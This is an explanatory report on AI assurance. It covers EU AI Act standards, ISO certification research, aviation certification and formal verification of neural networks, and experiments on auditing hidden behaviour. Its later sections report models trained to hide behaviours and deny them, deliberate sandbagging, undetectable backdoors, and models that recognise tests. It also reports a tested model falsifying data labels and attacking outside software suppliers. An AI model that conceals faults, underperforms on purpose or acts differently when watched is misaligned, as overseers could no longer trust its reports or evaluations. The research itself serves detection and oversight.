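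The Act does not give figures for acceptable accuracy or robustness. European standards bodies are writing harmonised standards to make the requirements more precise. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the Act it covers, but only after the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, and it cited their delay as a reason for postponing the duties. The draft standard on quality management, prEN 18286, reached public consultation in October 2025.

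An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not make an organisation compliant with the EU AI Act, as the Teleport auditor tells clients. The Slovenian standards institute SIST (2026) has published ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard, but adoption alone does not make it a harmonised standard. Certification may still save organisations some work, since BSI (2026) matches several of the standard's controls to the Act's articles on data and on monitoring after sale.

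### Whether certification improves results

ISO/IEC 42001 is too new for anyone to have measured its long-term effects. But ISO 9001 dates from 1987 and its environmental counterpart, ISO 14001, from 1996, and researchers have compared many companies certified to these standards with uncertified ones.

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 companies in California, matching those that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not. The adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Matching cannot remove every difference between the groups. For example, a company with ambitious managers may be more likely both to seek a certificate and to grow.

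A certificate might also bring growth by attracting customers. Terlaak and King (2006), in *The Effect of Certification with the ISO 9000 Quality Management Standard*, followed American manufacturing sites over 11 years. Sites grew faster after certification, but operational improvements did not explain the faster growth. The effect was larger where buyers found it harder to judge suppliers. Buyers of AI are often in that position, so a certificate could help a developer win customers even if its models became no safer.

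The results for ISO 14001 are more encouraging. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash analysed about 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations, after adjusting for the possibility that well-run facilities were more likely to join. But government inspectors were already checking these facilities against legal limits, and most AI models have no comparable limits or inspectors.

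Averages can also hide companies that adopt a standard only on paper. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001*, Boiral (2007) studied nine certified organisations in depth and found that much of the adoption was ceremonial, with official documents that did not match daily practice. Nine cases are too few to show how common this is. In *Firm self-regulation through international certifiable standards*, Christmann and Taylor (2006) surveyed companies in China certified under the ISO 9000 family of standards. Companies made more real use of the standard when their customers monitored them and might punish failures. This suggests that AI buyers who ask a supplier for the statement of applicability and recent test reports may get fuller adoption of the standard than those who accept the certificate alone.

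The way companies pay auditors matters too. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on pollution audits with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

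Companies seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certifier. Accreditation provides some protection that the ordinary Gujarat audits may have lacked. However, a certifier's judgement that a management system is effective cannot be checked as simply as the Gujarat auditors' readings, which the researchers could show were wrong only because someone could measure the smoke again.

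### Ritual and record

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power called auditing a ritual of verification. He argued that auditors find it expensive or impossible to examine complex work directly, so they examine the organisation's own system for controlling it. Organisations respond by producing whatever auditors can check, such as policies, signatures and minutes. Outsiders then take comfort from the audit but learn little about the work. After a scandal, people usually demand more auditing instead of asking whether it can do what they expect.

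The insurer's certificate fits this description well. The auditors checked the signature on a test report, and customers were reassured by a certificate that had little to do with the answers they received. Power's argument is weaker as a general claim, because Potoski and Prakash found that certified facilities complied better with environmental rules.

Defenders of management systems can also reply that careful record-keeping makes failures traceable. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the audit team to be able to trace signs of serious harm back to the relevant part of the management system. The Teleport auditor picks an event and asks the company to reconstruct it from the records alone. The Cloud Security Alliance wants developers to log each output with the time, a request number and the version of the model.

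Once the first customer complained about a refused claim, the insurer could use logs like these to find the version responsible, search for other long conversations in which the assistant had changed its answer, and write to those customers before they relied on the changed answer. The test report would show that nobody had tried a long conversation, so the insurer could add some to the test procedure. Without the logs, the insurer might not even be able to find out what the assistant had told the customer.

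The records would not explain why the assistant gave way when customers insisted. An investigator can trace a bad payment to the person who approved it and ask why. The insurer's investigator can trace a bad answer to a version of the model, its training data and the manager who signed the test report, but that manager doesn't know why the model gave it.

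## Certifying neural networks for aircraft

The insurer in the previous section kept its certificate even though nobody had tested its assistant on long conversations. Aviation regulators want evidence about the software itself, and more of it when a failure could do more harm. The main standard is DO-178C, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Transport Canada use to approve software for commercial aircraft. According to *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023), DO-178C covers everything from planning to testing and sorts software into levels from A, the most critical, to E.

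### From requirement to line of code

Suppose an aircraft needs a warning for pilots who forget to lower the wheels. An engineer writes a requirement that a horn shall sound when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. Other engineers break this into more detailed requirements, and a programmer writes code to meet them. The team records which lines of code implement each requirement, a practice called requirements traceability. They can then find any requirement that hasn't been implemented, and any code that serves no requirement and so probably shouldn't be there.

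Testers write tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. The standard asks for more at the higher levels:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition, shown to change the result on its own |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement in the code |
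| D | Minor | The main requirements, with no measure of code coverage |
| E | None | Nothing |

The horn's code contains one decision with two conditions. At level C, a single test at 400 feet with the wheels up could run every statement. Level B needs a second test in which the horn stays silent. Level A needs three tests: 400 feet with the wheels up, 600 feet with the wheels up, and 400 feet with the wheels down. Comparing the first with each of the others shows that height and wheel position can each change the result on their own.

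A coverage report is most useful when it shows code that the tests never ran. If a programmer had left in a line that silences the horn at one airport, tests based on the requirements would probably never run it, and the report would show that. The team would then have to justify the line or delete it.

### Full coverage from a single test

A programmer can trace the short program that runs a neural network back to a requirement, but can't do the same for the weights that determine the network's behaviour. Test coverage also fails to show how thoroughly the network has been tested. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test case can give 100% coverage.

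If a network had learned to keep the horn silent at one airport, the weights responsible would also be used at every other airport. A test anywhere would run them, so the coverage report would show no gap. Testers can still write tests from the requirements, but they can no longer rely on coverage gaps to reveal that the software does something nobody asked for. In a paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) describes the wider problem that engineers may be unable to specify learned behaviour fully by passing requirements down from the system to its parts.

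### Learning assurance

EASA's replacement is learning assurance, a set of planned steps for finding and correcting errors in how a model learns from data. When the agency proposed it, Aviation Today (2021) quoted its view that the main challenge was guaranteeing adequate performance on data the model had not seen. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint report by EASA and the company Daedalean, uses a W, with extra steps for managing data, training the model and verifying both.

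A company developing a camera system that points out other aircraft to the pilot would first define the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the network must work. These might be daylight, visibility of at least five kilometres, and other aircraft between 500 metres and three kilometres away. The definition limits what the company has to show and guides its choice of data. Competent teams can define this domain differently. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applied a new method to airborne collision avoidance and defined a more detailed domain than others had for the same task.

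The company then sets requirements for the data, such as completeness and label accuracy, and checks the data against them. Gaps in the data can cause unexpected errors. Aviation Week's *Daedalean Advances First AI Applications With EASA Project* describes a network that mistook a traffic cone for a helicopter. Its training images included the Robinson R66, whose rotor pylon has a similar triangular shape. The company could add pictures of cones, but only if someone thinks to include them.

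Testers can look for gaps by dividing the domain into boxes and counting the examples in each. Five conditions with ten bands each give 10⁵ = 100,000 boxes. To rule out a 5% failure rate in every box, testers would need 59 failure-free cases per box, or 5.9 million pictures. Even then, the boxes would not cover any condition that nobody had listed, such as the colour of the other aircraft.

During training, the company records the data, settings and software used for each version of the model, so that engineers can reconstruct how they produced it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA nevertheless prefers to rely as little as possible on the training environment and to focus on the finished model, whose weights stay fixed in service. A company that wants credit for its training process must separately show that its training tools are fit for that purpose.

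To verify the trained model, the company tests it on data kept out of training, using performance measures suited to the task, and adds disturbances such as image noise. EASA also asks for a numerical bound on how well the model generalises to new data. Such a bound normally holds only if the new data come from the same conditions as the old. Very rare failures are also hard to rule out by sampling.

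The last step concerns the aircraft's computer, which is usually smaller than the machines used for training and may store each weight with fewer digits. Suppose the camera system alerts the pilot when its score for "aircraft present" reaches 0.500. If the model gives 0.503 in the laboratory and 0.498 on the aircraft's processor, the pilot gets no alert. The company must document each conversion and show that it has not made the model worse. If the company later changes the processor, it must work out which checks to repeat.

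### What regulators had approved by 2026

EASA has been issuing this guidance in stages since 2021, and none of it is final. In the second version of its concept paper, from March 2024, EASA says that the document "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance". The proposed third version, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and systems that can work without a person present.

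Formal rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026. In September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal is to apply the general rules to particular fields of aviation.

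Manufacturers are also waiting for ED-324/ARP6983, a joint standard from two industry bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. It is meant to do for machine learning what DO-178C does for ordinary software. The committee began work in 2019, and in slides from August 2025 it gave June 2026 as the publication target (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). In June 2026, EUROCAE's annual report still listed the standard as under development (EUROCAE, 2026). According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA will not initially accept learned components at those two levels either.

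The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft emphasises how developers build a model more than how the finished model performs. Auditors would recognise this as the difference between a test of controls and a substantive test. The FAA wants each applicant to set requirements for the deployed model and show that the model meets them. These requirements include its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input and how fully the data cover the valid inputs.

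The clearest approval so far is for a modest function, recommending a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, makes a tool that does this, and replaced its slow conventional calculation with a small neural network. The FAA approved, at level D, a method Collins could use to show that the network complies with the regulations. This approval does not certify an installed product.

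Two features of the case made approval easier. DO-178C does not require code coverage at level D, so Collins did not have to find a replacement for it. The older calculation could also supply a reference answer for any input, and a camera system has no such reference. The approval is therefore weak evidence that regulators could accept a learned function whose failure might cause a crash.

AI certification in Europe has moved more slowly than EASA expected. Dubois (2024) reported in *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* that EASA's framework would allow it to certify an AI assistant for human operators in 2025. The AI levels, such as Level 1, describe how much the system does for the human and are separate from the levels A to E. EASA's September 2026 account to other authorities lists guidance, research and proposed rules, but no approved system.

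### What the ACAS Xu networks compute

Testing can only sample a network's behaviour, but for some small networks a computer can prove that a statement holds for every input in a given range. Researchers have tried this most often on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for an aircraft's computer. Engineers trained 45 small networks to approximate the table. The networks have about 600,000 parameters in total, which fit into 2.4 megabytes.

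Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft, called the intruder:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder, in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- v₁, the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- v₂, the intruder's speed, in feet per second

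Each network gives a score to five pieces of advice: clear of conflict (no need to turn), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. It uses 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height.

If an intruder is straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft, the system should not answer "clear of conflict". Researchers have written this as a condition on the inputs and outputs:

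If 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980 and v₂ ≥ 960, then "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.

An angle of 0.06 radians is about 3.4 degrees, and a ψ of at least 3.10 means the intruder's heading is within about 2.4 degrees of directly opposite. There are infinitely many inputs in this range, so testing cannot cover them all.

### How a solver proves the property

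The solver looks for a violation by searching for five numbers within the range that give "clear of conflict" the lowest score. If it finds them, they are a counterexample, and anyone can run the network on them to confirm the fault. If it shows that no such numbers exist, it has proved the property.

In these networks, the non-linear step between layers is a ReLU, max(0, z), which replaces a negative input z with zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. Without the ReLUs, the network would be a set of linear equations, which computers solve easily. Each ReLU adds two cases, depending on whether z is negative.

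A made-up network with one input and two ReLUs shows the method. Let x be the distance to an intruder in kilometres, between 0 and 2, and let d be the score for "clear of conflict" minus the score for turning:

d = 1.5 − max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x)

The property holds if d is always above zero. The solver first makes a rough estimate. Each ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1, so the estimate shows only that d is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove the property. This bound is too low because the two ReLUs cannot both give 1 for the same x. So the solver splits the range at x = 1. The first ReLU gives zero below that point and the second gives zero above it, so d is at least 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 in both halves. The two halves cover the whole range, so the solver has proved the property.

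If training had produced 0.8 instead of 1.5, the solver would have found a counterexample at x = 0, where d = 0.8 − 0 − 1 = −0.2.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, in six layers of 50. Checking every combination of active and inactive ReLUs separately would mean up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the main limit on such solvers. A solver from Stanford University, described in *Reluplex* (2017), reduces the problem. It lets a ReLU's input and output be temporarily inconsistent, repairs the inconsistencies as it goes, and splits a ReLU into two cases only when repair isn't enough. It can often rule out a huge number of combinations at once.

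A proof obtained this way covers inputs no tester would have thought of. It would also hold for a network that somehow detected tests and behaved well only during them, because the solver works from the weights and covers every input in the range.

### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

In 2017, Reluplex proved the head-on property for 42 of the 45 networks in about eight hours, an average of 11 minutes each. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. A third property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it. Each network had about 13,000 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers), and Reluplex could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods.

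Researchers now compare their verification tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the July 2026 edition, in which 13 tools competed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The competition still includes ACAS Xu, with 186 problems and a total time limit of six hours, or just under two minutes per problem on average. The largest network is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as one ACAS Xu network. Only 18 problems involve this classifier, and tools do not necessarily solve the problems they attempt.

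The number of parameters is also an incomplete measure of the difficulty. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so a property can describe a whole class of encounters. The large classifier has about 150,000 inputs. For image networks, researchers often prove only that the answer stays the same when each pixel in one picture changes slightly. A proof about one photograph of a helicopter does not cover a second photograph taken from another angle.

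The solvers can be wrong. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for an incorrect one. One entrant, SobolBox, sometimes reports that a property holds after its search has found no violation, which its developer acknowledges is not a proof. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built the second-place tool, vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. A good result in the competition is some evidence that a solver works, but a regulator would probably want it to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program could check.

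Rounding is also a problem, because many solvers assume exact arithmetic, while computers round numbers, and two computers can round differently. Ladner and colleagues explain that the competition used to accept counterexamples that broke a property only if a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. The 2026 rules still give points for these near misses if the network's output is within 0.0001 of a violation, but a near miss no longer counts against a tool that has proved the property. For an aircraft, a proof about the exact network would need a safety margin larger than any rounding error on the aircraft's processor.

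### What a proof leaves open

A solver proves only the formula it is given. The head-on property rules out "clear of conflict", but a network that always turned towards the intruder could satisfy it. The property also applies at an oddly short range. With speeds of at least 980 and 960 feet per second, the two aircraft close at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so from 1,800 feet apart they would meet in less than a second, when a turn could hardly help. The property is a good test for solvers, but a regulator would also want properties that cover the much earlier moments when turning can still prevent a collision.

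People have to decide which properties to prove, and verification won't reveal one they have left out. NASA (2024) includes a "validated functional intent" in its account of the evidence needed to certify learned components, so someone must check that the stated purpose is the right one before checking whether the network fulfils it. For ACAS Xu, engineers can compare the networks with the original table. They can also simulate complete encounters, which matters because the property being proved concerns a single piece of advice, while avoiding a collision depends on a series of them and on how the aircraft responds. Some solvers can analyse a network together with the motion of the vehicle it controls. This addresses more directly whether the vehicle will behave safely, but it is harder to prove.

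The proof also applies only while the inputs stay in the stated range, which excludes an intruder at 1,801 feet. A faulty sensor could report a distance of 5,000 feet when the true distance is 1,700, and the network could then give advice that is correct for the reported distance but not for the true one. The network has inputs for just one intruder, so a property about its five inputs cannot describe what should happen when there are two intruders.

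A small conventional program can check whether a neural network's inputs are within the intended range and hand control to a simpler system if they are not. Engineers can certify that program under DO-178C in the usual way. This check would work for distances and speeds, but it would miss a false reading that falls within the range. For a camera system, "within the range" might mean "a picture taken in daylight with good visibility", and recognising such a picture may require another neural network.

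### Why honesty has no such formula

The 2026 competition includes a network that classifies sentences, with about 4,000 parameters and each sentence supplied as 30 numbers. A solver can prove that the network gives the same answer throughout a small region around those numbers. But the region may leave out a rewording that any reader would consider equivalent, and may include points that match no sentence. Even with a small network and a fixed list of possible answers, it is hard to express what people mean in numbers.

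To prove that its chatbot is always honest, a company would need a range of inputs that covers any conversation a user might start and an output condition that separates honest answers from dishonest ones. Nobody has found a way to write such a condition. For ACAS Xu, the solver only has to compare five scores, but whether a chatbot's answer "the pharmacy is open" is true depends on the pharmacy, so the same answer to the same question can be true at noon but false at midnight.

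Honesty is also different from truth. Someone who repeats a false rumour in good faith is mistaken but not lying. A formula for honesty would therefore need to refer to what the chatbot treats as true, and researchers have no general method for finding that in the weights. The company could write narrower rules, such as one banning a certain phrase, but the chatbot could obey that rule and express the same lie in other words.

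The company might instead train a second network to score the chatbot's answers for honesty, and use a solver to prove that every answer scores above 0.9. The competition's new format for writing properties allows several networks in one formula, and one set of problems already combines two. The first network generates a picture of a vehicle at a requested distance, and the second evaluates the picture. For the chatbot, however, the proof would cover only the scores, and a lie could still score above 0.9 if the second network wrongly rated it as honest.

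Size is a separate obstacle, since large chatbots can have more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition. Faster solvers might overcome this, but they would still need a formula to prove. Until someone can write one, developers have to rely on grading samples of a chatbot's answers, which may miss important lies.

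## Experiments on whether auditors can find hidden behaviour

If an auditor grades a thousand of a chatbot's answers and finds no lies, the chatbot may be honest, or the auditor's method may be bad at finding lies. Nobody can tell which with an ordinary model, because there is no list of the faults the auditor should have found. Researchers have therefore begun to train faults into models deliberately and ask auditors who don't know what the faults are to look for them.

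### Planted defects as a test of the auditor

Other fields also test inspectors with planted problems. Airport scanners sometimes add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of a harmless bag to check whether the operator stops the bag. Software teams have planted known bugs in a program before a review. If the reviewers find 18 of 20 planted bugs, they have missed 10%, which gives the team an estimate of detection risk, a figure an auditor would otherwise have to guess.

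The team can also estimate how many real bugs remain. Suppose the reviewers find 27 real bugs. If they catch real bugs at the same 90% rate as planted ones, the program had 27 / 0.9 = 30 real bugs, and three remain. But if real bugs are subtler than planted ones and the reviewers catch only half of them, the program had 54, and 27 remain.

The experiment also needs some clean cases. An operator who stopped every bag would catch every planted weapon and be useless to the airport.

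### Fifty-six models with a known secret

Earlier experiments of this kind used only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) uses 56, all trained from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user or promoting itself, appear in many answers, while others appear only in particular circumstances. One model leans towards Russia's interests when it discusses policy, one invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and one gives Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

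The researchers instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training the model on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or on documents that described it. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to confess. They used two methods for this, one of which worked better than the other. The combinations produced 56 models, and all of them still showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

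The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small AI model from Anthropic. In every configuration, it could chat with the model under investigation, including giving it instructions and asking follow-up questions. The researchers compared 13 configurations, one with chat alone and 12 with an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the auditor had to list ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The auditor investigated each model 16 times in each configuration, which makes 896 audits per configuration and 11,648 in all.

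| Tool available in addition to chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, many prompts at once | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, many prompts at once | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, many prompts at once | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
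| "Honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three best tools all take the model out of its usual role as an assistant answering a question. With chat alone, the investigator rarely identified the behaviour of the model that praised Anthropic's researchers. One of the three tools exposed it by making the model write the user's messages, in which it kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then posed as staff of different AI companies and found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on how the researchers had instilled the behaviour.

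Five of the 12 tools were white-box, meaning that they read or altered the model's internal activity. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator's success rate was three to four percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

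The model's training affected the investigator's success rate about as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of audits of the hardest type, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. On that type, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. The best tool scored 58.0% overall, but it found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two types that had learned from documents, which implies an average of about 31% for the other two.

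The auditor of payments in the earlier example could accept a detection risk of 12.5%. In these experiments, the risk was 64.5% with chat alone and 42% with the best tool. Failures were far from independent, so repeating the audit would help less than it would if every audit had an independent 42% chance of failure. In that case, two audits would both fail only 18% of the time. With chat alone, the investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits. It found an aversion to AI regulation in only one of 16 audits of the easiest type of model, so most repeats would have missed it again.

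Haiku 4.5 is weak by the standards of late 2026, and a stronger investigator might do better. The scoring was also generous, since nine wrong guesses carried no penalty. Every model had a hidden behaviour, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

### Why useful tools often failed to help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Several tools that passed this check did not help the investigator find the behaviour.

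In two thirds of the audits where the investigator could make the model continue raw text one prompt at a time, it never did. When it could supply the first words of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The batch versions did better partly because a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts for each request, so the investigator didn't have to think of them.

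Other tools misled the investigator. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern high-stakes sabotage. Investigators who read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used their questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Petri did help with giving in to users who are wrong, a behaviour that appears over several turns. The investigator found it in 41 of 64 audits instead of 17. But the number of audits in which it found the animal welfare behaviour fell from 60 to 37. Honesty steering hurt results more, because the altered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator then looked for those faults.

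Investigators can misinterpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A white-box tool identified features of the model's internal activity connected with the input and output format of programming contests, but the investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more excitable as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this change correctly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery.

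Human auditors have the same trouble with new software that flags thousands of unusual transactions. The PCAOB's walkthrough avoids some of this trouble because a written policy sets out what should happen at each step. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour has no such policy and must think of a possible fault before testing for it. People may be better at this than Haiku 4.5 was. In an earlier game that Sheshadri and colleagues describe, three of four human teams found a model's hidden objective.

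### Models that underperform on purpose

A developer may decide how many safeguards a model needs by testing whether it can, for example, break into computers. If the model deliberately does badly on the test, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer will use too few safeguards. Taylor, Black and colleagues reported an auditing game on this problem in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (December 2025). Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

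One team of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, underperformed on some tasks, and the team had to prove that each could do at least ten percentage points better on one of those tasks. The other three were benign, though two had odd behaviours meant to confuse the auditors, such as switching languages or using many double negatives. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were underperforming, then another 80 person-hours in which it could also train the models.

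| Model | The truth | Auditors' confidence that it underperformed, before training access | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they flagged all three benign models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". The rules probably led them to overstate their confidence, since they could win only by assigning a probability of guilt of at least 90% to the guilty models and at most 50% to the others.

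Someone tossing a coin for each of the five models would expect to get two or three right, but about 19% of the time they would get one or none right, doing as badly as the auditors did in the first phase. Five models are therefore too few to show that the methods are worse than guessing. The game is more useful as a record of how the auditors went wrong.

The auditors relied heavily on reading transcripts, where ordinary mistakes can look deliberate. An AI assistant helping them suggested that Baobab's score of 49.9% on a science test, so close to 50%, might be calculated to avoid suspicion. Yew was a copy of a small, weak model with extra layers that did nothing. The auditors expected a model of its apparent size to do better, so they found its failures suspicious.

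They also tried different instructions, hoping that an underperforming model would suddenly improve, but benign models improved too, sometimes after irrelevant text such as Bible verses. One white-box method did point to Cedar. The auditors trained a simple detector, called a probe, to recognise internal activity associated with dishonesty, and it gave high readings for Cedar on many tasks. But double negatives also produced high readings, and the auditors did not trust the probe enough to act on its results.

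### What one training example revealed

In the second phase, the auditors trained the suspect model on one transcript of a stronger model solving a problem correctly. Cedar then performed at least as well as it could when not underperforming. This was the only method that gave the auditors strong evidence against Cedar. They ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking puzzles, but Taylor and colleagues found after the game that it raised Oak's score on them by about 35 percentage points.

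The method is less reliable for telling which models have hidden behaviour. Baobab had none, but one demonstration raised its science test score by ten points, and the auditors continued to suspect it. Most models scored almost perfectly at noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. The size of the gain was also misleading, since Oak's underperformance had lowered its score by only 13 points.

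Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend using such training as a precaution. A developer who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train it briefly on the task and use the higher score, without having to decide whether the model scored low deliberately before. This is practical, but auditors must be able to change the weights of a copy of the model, which is more access than they usually get. The method also needs tasks with right answers, such as puzzles, where demonstrations can raise a low score. A secret preference for one country doesn't produce a low score, so auditors can't look for it this way.

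### Planted and naturally arising behaviour

Auditors worry most about faults that arise in training without anyone intending them. Like most work in this area, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses planted faults because the truth about natural ones is often unknown, but it plants some of them less directly. In one case, the researchers trained a model only on conversations in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it, then checked whether the model would also confirm wrong answers. A fault that appears as a side effect of training like this is closer to a natural one than a fault the model copies from examples.

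Planted faults could be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training of the kind they used changes a small, readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a fault that developed gradually might be more spread out. But planted faults could also be harder to find, because Cedar and Oak had learned to underperform without needing to reason about it first. A model that decided for itself to fail a test might reason about it in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that many models produce before answering, which an auditor could read. However, such a model might also adapt to the auditor's methods, which Cedar could not do.

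A detection rate for planted faults can therefore overstate or understate the rate for natural ones. It is more useful for ruling methods out, because if a method misses most planted faults, there is no reason to trust it when it finds none. Even the best methods have theoretical limits. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a defect that no efficient test of the model's answers can detect.

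Newer experiments are also starting to measure false alarms. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (November 2026) pairs each of five faulty models with a control trained on the same requests but with good answers. An auditing method has to flag the faulty model and clear the control. The faults appear only when the model's instructions suggest that few people are watching. One model gives practical advice without mentioning a danger the user has described, and another stops working through a list of tasks after completing between 25% and 60% of them.

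Auditors also find faults that nobody planted. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, includes results from two outside testers. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task and found that it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking contests, where it attacked outside software suppliers in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out.

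These rates show why the number of runs matters. If Apollo had run its task on Astra only 100 times, as it did with Sol, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no false labels. It would have needed 1,761 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. These figures cover only behaviours the testers thought to look for. Nobody knows how many others there were to find, which experimenters do know when they plant the faults themselves.

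### How well models recognise tests

All of these methods assume that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and showed them to 12 models. After each record, they asked the model up to five questions, such as whether the user seemed to already know what a good answer would look like. The record's score was the share of replies that pointed to a test.

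AUROC, the measure used to summarise the scores, is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen test a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing would produce 0.5 and perfect recognition would produce 1. The 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model tested from each company did better than that company's older ones.

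Asking a model about tests measures what it can do when asked, but it might not think about tests otherwise. The model might also answer dishonestly, and Li and colleagues could not check whether it did. The real conversations they used came from public collections and may differ from a company's actual traffic. The choice of conversations also affects the result, because all the models judged those involving Claude more natural than those involving GPT or Gemini.

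Recognition of tests also shows up in models' internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe of this activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models examined, with an AUROC above 0.7.

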